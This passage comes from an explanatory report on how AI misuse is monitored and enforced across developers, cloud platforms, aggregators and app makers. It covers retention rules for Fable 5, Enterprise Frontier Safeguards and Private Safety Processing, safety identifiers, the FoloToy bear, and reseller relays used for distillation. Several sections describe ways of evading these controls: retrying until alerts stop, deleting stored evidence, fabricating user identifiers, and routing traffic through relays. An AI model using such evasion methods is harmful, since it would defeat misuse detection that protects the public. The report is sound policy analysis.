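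The rule hurt Anthropic's business. In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it too. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles.

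Anthropic's willingness to lose sales suggests that it believed its own argument. That willingness doesn't show how many attacks the stored text has helped detect, or that 30 days is the right period.

### The June withdrawal

AWS removed Fable 5 from Bedrock three days after the launch, for an unrelated reason. On 12 June, it announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government export-control directive. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. InfoQ advised customers who had turned on data sharing during those three days to restore their previous setting.

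Access later returned. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, as generally available on Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. The Mythos models are still limited to approved partners.

The withdrawal shows how quickly a developer and a cloud platform can cut off a whole model. They didn't need to read prompts or identify customers, which are the slow parts of enforcement against an individual abuser.

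### What the clouds store now

By early November 2026, AWS had taken over the storage and the human review. The documentation that AWS publishes for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, sets out the new rules:

- AWS stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and searches it automatically for abuse.
- AWS staff may read traffic that the classifiers flag.
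- AWS doesn't share the stored prompts and outputs with model developers.
- For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to store nothing.

These rules probably apply to Bedrock in general, because the documentation refers readers to a separate guide for anything specific to the European cloud and, according to Anthropic's current help article, data retained through Bedrock is stored inside AWS. The list of models doesn't include Fable 5.2, which became a Covered Model on 9 November, but Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to it on every platform.

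After a flag, AWS can still question or suspend the customer as before, but one of its employees can now read the conversation first.

Customers who use Covered Models on Google's Agent Platform also have to turn on retention, and the data stays in Google's cloud. In Foundry, the retention setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to group and bill a customer's services. A customer with ZDR therefore has to create a separate subscription for Fable. If a company uses both Claude and OpenAI's models in Foundry, Anthropic's reviewers would presumably handle flagged text from Claude, because Anthropic operates it there, while Microsoft's reviewers handle flagged text from OpenAI's models.

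Keeping the data inside each cloud meets Farris's main objection, but it makes enforcement harder when a campaign is split across platforms. Under the June arrangement, Anthropic received the traffic from Bedrock and could have compared it with traffic from elsewhere. Now AWS and Google each see only their own part of such a campaign, and anonymised classifier results of the kind AWS described in April wouldn't show that the parts belonged together.

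The new arrangement also gives AWS the final judgment on its own paying customers. In April, AWS could say it never saw what a customer was doing. Now that it has the evidence, AWS would find it harder to excuse not acting against a profitable customer who misuses the models.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since built systems that keep conversation histories without routinely letting their staff read them. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported the start of a public beta in November.

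Under EFS, a customer that stores its records in its own cloud account chooses the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the access logs. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud platform keeps a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials.

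If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in the customer's own records. The team can feed the cases into the software it already uses to track security alerts.

AWS runs the detection for customers who buy Claude through Bedrock, and Google runs it for those who buy through Google's cloud. In both cases, the data never leaves that cloud. Anthropic provides the detection for customers of its own platform. Planned support for Foundry had not yet arrived as of late November.

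Anthropic lets customers choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

While they waited for EFS, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR. AWS set this exception to end on 31 December 2026. Anthropic had called stored history "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks, but it went without that history for months for some of its largest customers. To limit the risk, it restricted the exception to customers' internal business applications, though some products built on Claude could extend it to their business customers. The parcel company's public delivery assistant wouldn't qualify as an internal application.

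### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. The consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* reports that OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, and summarises OpenAI's technical guide:

1. A classifier picks out an interaction, or the system selects it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.
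3. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete records sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index of the records and a note of where they are, but no copy.

Automated systems can then look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity, so a customer who appeals against enforcement may choose to show OpenAI the underlying text.

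OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the encrypted text and the customer holds the keys. Its current documentation includes a related option called Private Retention, which OpenAI can require particular customers to accept for particular models. Under this option, OpenAI keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own systems, and its staff don't read it unless the law requires them to.

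| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage |
| What the system analyses over time | A rolling window of traffic | Interactions that a classifier or sample selects |
| Who can hold the keys | Customer | Customer; OpenAI's key alone can't then decrypt a record |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic, AWS or Google, depending on the platform | OpenAI |
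| What the customer receives | A case without prompts or answers | The full alert |
| What the developer's staff receive | No human review required | Category and severity |

What each system stores affects what it can find. Suppose an attacker splits a job into five requests, and a detector needs any three of them to recognise the attack. A system that keeps all traffic has all five. If each request independently has a 40% chance of selection, a system that keeps only selected traffic will have at least three of them about 32% of the time.

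OpenAI could raise the odds of having enough evidence to 94% by giving each request an 80% chance of selection, but it would also store far more innocent text. AWS faces the same trade-off when it stores only flagged traffic for OpenAI's models on Bedrock.

### Is it still zero retention?

Some critics think the new systems stretch the meaning of ZDR. Popular AI (2026) argues in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's cloud is different from keeping no copy. Convective makes a similar point about OpenAI's system, since customers may now hold up to 30 days of encrypted conversations that their own retention policies have to cover.

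Stored text can also end up in court. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, a court in the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

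The same article warns that a company's software may be able to read the data even if the company promises that its employees can't. The software has to decrypt the text to search it. In early September, neither company had explained in detail how this would work, published its criteria for unsafe activity or released an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which makes its design easier to examine but doesn't replace an independent audit.

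CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but hard for customers to verify. Security teams have long worked from signals derived from data they don't read. Gogia also argues that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

Technology can strengthen these promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data even while a program is using it, and remote attestation lets a customer check what software is running on a distant machine. Customers would then have to take less on trust. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Customers who have checked one version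 of the detector would have to check the next one too.

Many large customers seem content with the compromise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the head of information security at Wells Fargo as saying that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Banks already monitor their own staff closely and employ people who are cleared to read sensitive records. A small app developer does neither, so the same alert may go unread.

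### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Alerting the customer works well when an API key is stolen, because the customer wants the attack to stop and can cancel the key within minutes. It also works against a rogue employee if someone else receives the alert.

Alerting the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. If the people behind such an operation were the customer, they would learn from the alert that their activity had been detected. They could then change their method and try again until the alerts stopped, much as dishonest merchants used refunds to keep their chargebacks low.

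A dishonest customer also controls the evidence, so it could delete the stored conversations or withdraw the keys. OpenAI could use its index to notice that a record had gone missing early. That wouldn't prove misuse, but it would be a good reason to end the customer's ZDR.

OpenAI can also act on the alert alone, but an alert about hacking doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed to a security test. OpenAI would have to ask the customer, and a dishonest customer could send a forged contract or only the harmless part of a conversation. Suspending every customer who triggered a serious alert would catch more attackers but would also cut off honest security firms.

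OpenAI has kept a stronger power for such cases, called Safety Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, then store and read the content its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing. A customer misusing the models could then stop or move elsewhere, and OpenAI still couldn't read earlier conversations unless the customer handed them over.

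Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes alerts to the customer but mentions none to Anthropic's enforcement team. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the platform runs the detection, so it is better placed than Anthropic to notice a customer who ignores repeated cases. For customers using the temporary ZDR exception, Anthropic still checks each request as it arrives, enforces its usage policy and can withdraw the exception in response to misuse. Those checks can stop an openly harmful request but are weakest against attacks split across requests, which led Anthropic to require storage.

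The best protection against dishonest customers is to keep them out of these programmes. Both companies offer ZDR only to customers they approve, which should exclude a scammer with a throwaway email address. A front company with a convincing website might still get through, as shell companies did with acquiring banks. The approval check matters more here than for an ordinary account because the developer will find it harder to correct a mistake later.

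Approval will matter more as models move into customers' own buildings. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that from December 2026, customers can run Claude in their own data centres on systems that AWS manages, and that neither AWS nor Anthropic can access their data. The service includes Claude Fable in a limited number of regions, and Anthropic's storage rule applies wherever that model is available. Any search for patterns of misuse would have to run inside the customer's perimeter, and if the customer were the attacker, no outside reviewer could read the conversations without the customer's help.

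## How app developers are made to police their users

When neither the model developer nor the cloud platform can read the conversations, the app developer is the only company that can watch for misuse. Model developers make app developers do this through contract terms, free software and the threat of cutting off access.

### From approving apps to monitoring them

OpenAI used to check apps before they launched. The change history in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists case-by-case requirements from March 2021 and App Review from March 2022. In October 2022, developers still had to submit their apps but no longer had to wait for approval. Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

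Approving apps in advance is slow, but developers who registered their apps told OpenAI what each one was for, and that information can reduce a central detector's false alarms. Without registration, OpenAI has to infer each app's purpose from its traffic.

OpenAI has since brought back approval for a much smaller group. Since 20 November 2026, its prior approval has been required for any company that gives third parties direct access to its models and for anyone who uses them for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. An app that only uses a model to power its own features is exempt, so the parcel company could have launched its delivery assistant without approval if it had built it on an OpenAI model.

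### Duties that come with the contract

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement lets it ask a customer to suspend an end user who breaks the rules. If the customer doesn't act promptly, OpenAI may suspend that user's account itself. It can do this only for accounts on its own services, because it can't close a login that belongs to the customer's own app.

Developers of apps for children have extra duties. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires them to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for their users' age. These steps may include content filters, age checks, and monitoring with a way to escalate dangerous conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to audit these developers and can suspend those that repeatedly or seriously fail to comply.

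Both developers also require some disclosures, such as OpenAI's rule on synthetic voices. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* require customers to tell their users that factual statements in the model's answers may be false and need checking. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy also required public-facing chatbots to disclose that they were AI. Disclosure rules are easy to follow and enforce because anyone can open the app and look for the notice, whereas outsiders can't see whether the company behind the app reads its abuse reports.

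OpenAI places the heaviest duty on customers with zero data retention (ZDR) or modified abuse monitoring. It states that these customers "are responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies". They must also meet any legal requirements on moderation and reporting.

OpenAI's ordinary contract already makes customers responsible for what their users do. The practical difference under zero data retention (ZDR) is that OpenAI has no stored conversations to check whether customers are policing their users. It can still classify each request as it arrives, and if its software detects a possible image of child sexual abuse in an upload, it keeps the image for human review despite ZDR.

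OpenAI tells developers not to process the personal data of children under 13 unless they have first set up zero data retention (ZDR). This protects children's privacy, but it leaves OpenAI with the least evidence about apps for the youngest users, and most reliant on those apps' developers to catch misuse.

### Free tools, and who has to act on them

OpenAI gives developers a free classifier, the Moderation API, which scores text and images for several kinds of harm. A developer can request the scores together with the model's answer. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide explains that the model still generates its answer normally, so the app has to check the scores and act on them before showing the answer to the user.

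OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the classifier is no substitute for dedicated tools against child sexual abuse material, and that its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. The guide recommends matching uploads against databases of known abuse images, banning offenders and watching for their return. OpenAI has also published ready-made safety policies for teenage users that developers can adapt, but describes them as a starting point.

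OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users register and log in. Asking for a payment card or identity document further reduces the risk of misuse but drives some honest users away. The guide also suggests limiting what users can type and, where possible, choosing replies from a vetted set instead of generating new ones.

That last suggestion would solve the parcel company's problem. If its assistant could only look up a parcel, change a delivery date or pass the customer to a person, nobody could make it write a fake delivery notice. Neither AWS nor Anthropic could impose that restriction without knowing what the app was supposed to do. The parcel company would lose some flexibility, but no one would have to read the chats.

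### Blocking one user instead of the whole app

An app developer can also help OpenAI single out an abuser by sending a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each end user. The developer can make the code by hashing the user's email address, which means running it through a calculation that is hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how this works for its GPT-5 models:

1. The app sends the user's code with every request.
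2. OpenAI's classifiers sort requests by risk.
3. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the answer while it runs more checks.
4. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the code. Every later GPT-5 request with that code fails.

An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to the model. According to the guide, OpenAI currently uses these restrictions on identifiers for suspicious biology or chemistry activity, so they wouldn't apply to someone writing fake delivery notices.

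OpenAI applies a similar system to its specialised hacking models. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily cut off all of an organisation's access over suspicious activity if the organisation hasn't supplied user identifiers. If it has, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

Suppose a tutoring app has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking how to culture a dangerous pathogen. With user identifiers, OpenAI can block only that student, rather than having to tolerate the requests or cut off everyone. The app developer also benefits, because it learns which account to investigate.

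But identifiers are optional, and only as reliable as the app that creates them. A blocked student who opens a new account gets a new identifier, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. People who use an app without logging in may get a new identifier each session. A dishonest developer could invent a new one for every request, making one heavy abuser look like thousands of occasional users.

OpenAI also says it can't currently unblock an individual code. The tutoring app could restore a wrongly blocked student's access by issuing a new code, but it could do the same for a paying subscriber who had broken the rules. To guard against this, OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations.

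Codes may be less useful against abusers who move between apps. If two apps hash the same email address in the same way, they will produce the same code, and OpenAI could in principle connect the accounts. If the apps use their own customer numbers instead, OpenAI cannot connect the accounts this way, which protects users' privacy but also lets an abuser start again on another app.

Some developers doubt that the codes make any difference. A contributor to *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, had never heard of a case where sending one saved an organisation from a ban. One post is weak evidence, but a developer who shares that doubt has little reason to do the extra programming.

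### Aggregators

App developers can also buy model access through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which adds another company to the chain. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), customers must follow the terms of each model they use and make their own customers follow them too. They must also give OpenRouter any information it reasonably requests to confirm their compliance. OpenRouter can cut off a customer if it suspects them of a violation or if the model's provider asks it to.

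OpenRouter reserves the right to screen prompts but accepts no duty to control them. It says it uses automated tools to look for known child sexual abuse material and malware. A fake delivery notice is neither, so the model's provider or the app developer would have to catch it. OpenRouter also sorts prompts into categories to publish statistics on how people use models. It doesn't link the categories to accounts, and it doesn't store the prompts after sorting them unless the customer has opted in to logging.

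The aggregator knows little about its customers at sign-up. It may ask for an email address or other contact information, and customers can buy as little as $5 of credit with Stripe or cryptocurrency. It tries to tell the model provider which country each request came from, but warns that the location may be wrong. Customers also promise not to use proxies to reach models barred in their location. Model developers' country bans therefore depend partly on the aggregator's location estimate and on customers keeping their promise.

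According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, if an app supplies a code for each end user and the model provider requires one, OpenRouter combines the code with its own hashed identity and sends the provider the result, but never the original code. If the app supplies no code, all its requests share one identity, and a block that one user triggers can affect the whole account. An organisation can also register its users with OpenRouter and later deactivate one, but deactivation doesn't stop that person's requests, so the app has to refuse them itself.

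Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, passes codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), it does this even when a cloud platform hosts the model, and it keeps the same code when a request switches from one provider to another. This could help expose misuse split between clouds if the companies receiving the codes compared them.

Customers who lose access through an aggregator may have trouble appealing. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) makes them solely responsible for breaches of a model's terms and directs them to resolve any suspension with the model's provider, where they may have no account. Valve had a similar problem with its banks and Mastercard.

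### FoloToy's teddy bear

An app developer's own product can be the problem, as it was with Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and other AI toys and published its findings on 13 November 2025.

PIRG described the bear as "particularly sexually explicit" and found that it explained where to find knives, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) adds that it explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, discussed sexual matters in depth. The tests did not show how often children had heard such responses.

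OpenAI responded by cutting off FoloToy, telling PIRG that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. FoloToy also took its toys off the market. It later said it had spent a week reviewing and testing them and had strengthened their content moderation. It restarted sales before the end of the month.

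The suspension seems to have been just as short. Futurism found that FoloToy's website was offering customers two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as the AI behind Kumma. This strongly suggests FoloToy had regained access, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had restored its account or FoloToy was buying the models through another company.

Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that OpenAI had told the press it used classifiers to help ensure that nobody used its services to harm minors. The suspension became public only after PIRG's report, whatever the classifiers had found. PIRG had an advantage over OpenAI because it knew the product was a teddy bear. A frank answer about sex could be acceptable in an app for adults, and the text alone may not reveal that a toy will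 read it aloud.

Safety identifiers would not have helped, because a child who asks a toy a question has done nothing wrong. OpenAI needed to know what the product was and to test it, which a reviewer could have done before launch. OpenAI also had limited power over FoloToy, because FoloToy let customers choose which AI ran the bear. If OpenAI had permanently denied FoloToy access, the toy maker might have used another developer's model.

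### Claude in Palantir's military software

Enforcement is harder still when the end user is a government. Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies within its software, hosted on AWS. Anthropic had already made exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies. According to its announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024), these agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, but the restrictions on designing or using weapons still applied.

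In February 2026, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic setting such limits and wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused to drop two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

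Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. In June 2026, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Amodei's answer doesn't show that anyone broke Anthropic's policy. Claude may have had no part in the strike, or done something the policy allowed, such as summarising a report. A developer that doesn't know whether its model was involved can't judge whether the use was permitted. Anthropic would have to rely on Palantir or the Pentagon to tell it, and the information could be classified. Palantir also had little commercial reason to police the Pentagon for Anthropic, since the Pentagon was its customer.

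### How often apps break the rules

Individual cases don't show how common violations are. One of the larger audits, *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025), used an automated system to question 782 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. It covered three areas (romance, cybersecurity and academic work) and found signs of policy violations in 58.7% of the GPTs.

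That figure can't be applied to AI apps in general, because the researchers chose areas where violations were likely. They also traced much of the problem to OpenAI's underlying models, though the custom instructions sometimes made it worse. Custom GPTs run inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls both the store and the users' accounts. The high rate therefore suggests that a developer with much more direct control can still leave many violations in place, but it isn't evidence that delegation caused the failures.

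OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, which cover outside services that connect to ChatGPT, let OpenAI review or remove an app but do not require it to monitor what the app does. An app could therefore break the rules for some time before anyone at OpenAI looked at it.

App developers also have little information about their chances of being caught. Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models' *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of ten leading model developers, all ten published their usage rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when they took action. OpenAI now publishes far more about its procedures, including the warnings and the usual seven-day period, but developers can't tell from these how often OpenAI uses them.

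### Why app developers do too little, and what they do best

For a small company, ignoring misuse can be cheaper than monitoring for it. Suppose an app makes $200,000 a year in profit and adequate monitoring would cost $40,000. A two-week suspension would cost the company about $7,700 in lost profit, so monitoring wouldn't pay for itself even if the app were certain to be suspended once a year without it.

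If a permanent ban cost the company three years of profit, or $600,000, monitoring would be worthwhile once it cut the chance of a ban by 7 percentage points. The length of a suspension can therefore matter as much as the chance of detection. These figures are hypothetical and leave out damage to the company's reputation, which could matter a great deal to a toymaker. FoloToy seems to have regained access within weeks, which other small developers may find reassuring.

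Monitoring can also reduce revenue when the abusers are paying customers, and it creates work the company would rather avoid, since someone has to investigate reports and answer appeals. Free classifiers lower the cost of detection but don't offset the lost revenue or the extra work.

Large model developers can afford the work but often lack the context. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a similar split when one company modifies another's model. The original developer can't predict every risk that the modification may create, and the company making it may not know enough about the model to recognise the danger. The paper excludes companies that use a model unmodified, but the parcel company is in much the same position. It knows what its customers need and probably doesn't know the latest ways to jailbreak Claude.

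App developers are most useful for decisions that depend on their product and users. A security company can ask a customer to prove that it owns a network before testing it. A school can ask a student about a worrying conversation, and a toymaker can decide that its talking bear should never discuss sex. A model developer would have to ask the app developer for the facts behind each of these decisions.

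The advantage disappears when the app developer is careless or dishonest, because the model developer then depends on the company it should be checking. PIRG avoided this problem by buying the product and talking to it. OpenAI could test apps the same way, without reading real users' conversations, if it knew which apps to buy.

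## Resellers that hide the user

FoloToy had an account in its own name, so OpenAI knew which company to suspend once PIRG tested the bear. Unauthorised resellers make it much harder to know whom to suspend. They get accounts with a model developer or a cloud platform, hide what the accounts are for, and sell access to people the developer has never dealt with. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell access to their models in China, and most of the published evidence concerns resellers with Chinese customers.

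### One account, many users

Many of these resellers run relays, which are servers that forward requests from many customers through accounts the reseller controls and pass back the answers. The model developer sees the reseller's account, payment details and internet address, but not the customer's.

Anthropic found an example when it investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had written the whole application in about an hour.

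Relays also make detectors that track a user's history less reliable. If a relay sent requests from a dozen unrelated customers through one account, Magnet, for example, would combine them into one tally and might flag an attack that nobody was planning. If the relay spread one customer's requests over several accounts, Magnet could miss a real attack.

Banning a reseller's account doesn't identify its customers, and the reseller can switch to another account. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the platform's relays. The operator was back within days, and the scientists could still reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

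### Why resold access is cheap

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied this market in 2026 for the newsletter ChinaTalk through desk research and informal conversations. Qian found that customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI labs. They usually pay 1 yuan for usage that officially costs $1, and Qian puts the discounts at 70% to 90%.

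Different businesses supply the accounts, run the relays and sell access to individuals, and almost none does all three. If a developer shuts down one relay, the account suppliers and customers remain. Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours.

Resellers can afford these prices partly because they often don't pay full price. They use free credits and discounts, split subscriptions between customers and sometimes pay with stolen cards. The programmer Willison (2026) adds that some send their customers' requests through other companies' unprotected support bots. The parcel company's delivery assistant could be one of those bots, in which case the company would be paying for strangers' requests.

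Resellers can also make money from their customers' conversations. Records of programmers working with Claude are useful for training other models. Qian reported claims that relay operators sold these records, but couldn't verify that they did so systematically. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also reported that MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, had set up a relay business through a shell company with no obvious link to the lab. The business sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concluded that it was meant to collect training data.

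A reseller that sells conversations gains from every request, including harmful ones. It may have the payment details and message history that an investigator would need, but handing them over would expose its own business.

Some buyers use resold access to commit fraud. According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio used it to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude, and these profiles talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026.

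Card networks have limited power over these resellers. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of 100 services surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, and that resellers also take payment through the Chinese apps WeChat and Alipay. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after US companies released new models. Labs may have been rushing to copy the models, or programmers may have wanted to try them. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, could not confirm the cause.

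### How many relays there are

The two counts of relay servers that appeared in September 2026 both came from the security company Team Cymru, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). The company confirmed 10,867 relays during eight days of scanning, and the total later grew to more than 80,000.

Neither figure is a count of resellers. One business can run many servers, and a group of friends can run a relay for themselves, because the software is free.

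The relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no company hosted more than about 11% of them. Pressuring a few hosting companies would therefore achieve much less than pressuring the few banks that served spam-advertised shops.

In one cluster hosted in the United States, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. That imbalance could come from large-scale automated querying, but it could also come from programming tools, which send long files and get back short edits. Team Cymru couldn't read the traffic, so it couldn't tell which it was.

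### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented use of relays is distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy programmer.

The resellers' networks spread traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

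Anthropic identified the labs mainly from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Details in other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same groups on their own platforms. As in Khilar's experiments, investigators can use a few accounts known to belong to a campaign to find the rest.

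Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't easily check these findings because they rest on account data that Anthropic and its partners hold. Anthropic competes with the labs it accused and used the report to argue for export controls it already supported. TechInformed noted at the time that none of the three labs had responded publicly. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since AI companies routinely distil their own models.

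The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA later made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including all three labs, in a September report described by Caixin Global (2026). The report strengthens the case, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the AI companies.

Anthropic's September report covers seven labs. The table compares the report's exchange counts with the February counts for the labs that have a published total.

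| Lab | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| Alibaba | not included | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not included | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not included | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

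Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, 28.8 million exchanges from April to June. The two figures cover overlapping periods, so the rise probably reflects both a growing campaign and earlier traffic that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba.

The counts measure how much the labs took, not how much their models improved, but they show that the practice continued after the February report and the bans. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so rival labs were using the same resellers.

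### What buyers get

Resellers can deceive their customers as well as the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services by searching the published code of academic papers, and 187 papers had used them. The operators of 15 did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The researchers tested three of the 17 services in depth between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each service, making 24 combinations. They sent each one a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. The technique was right 96% of the time on servers whose real model they knew.

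In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model from Zhipu, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5. Some mismatches favored the buyer, such as a supposed GPT-5-mini that behaved like the full GPT-5. Higher prices were not associated with more accurate answers.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions when the study's researchers used it directly, but about 37% through each of the three services. Qian cites the gap as evidence of swapped models, but the fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at every service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the right model with its reasoning turned down to save money.

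A fingerprint can't prove which model gave an answer, and three popular services may not be typical of the market. The study also didn't test Claude, the model most reports about Chinese relays focus on.

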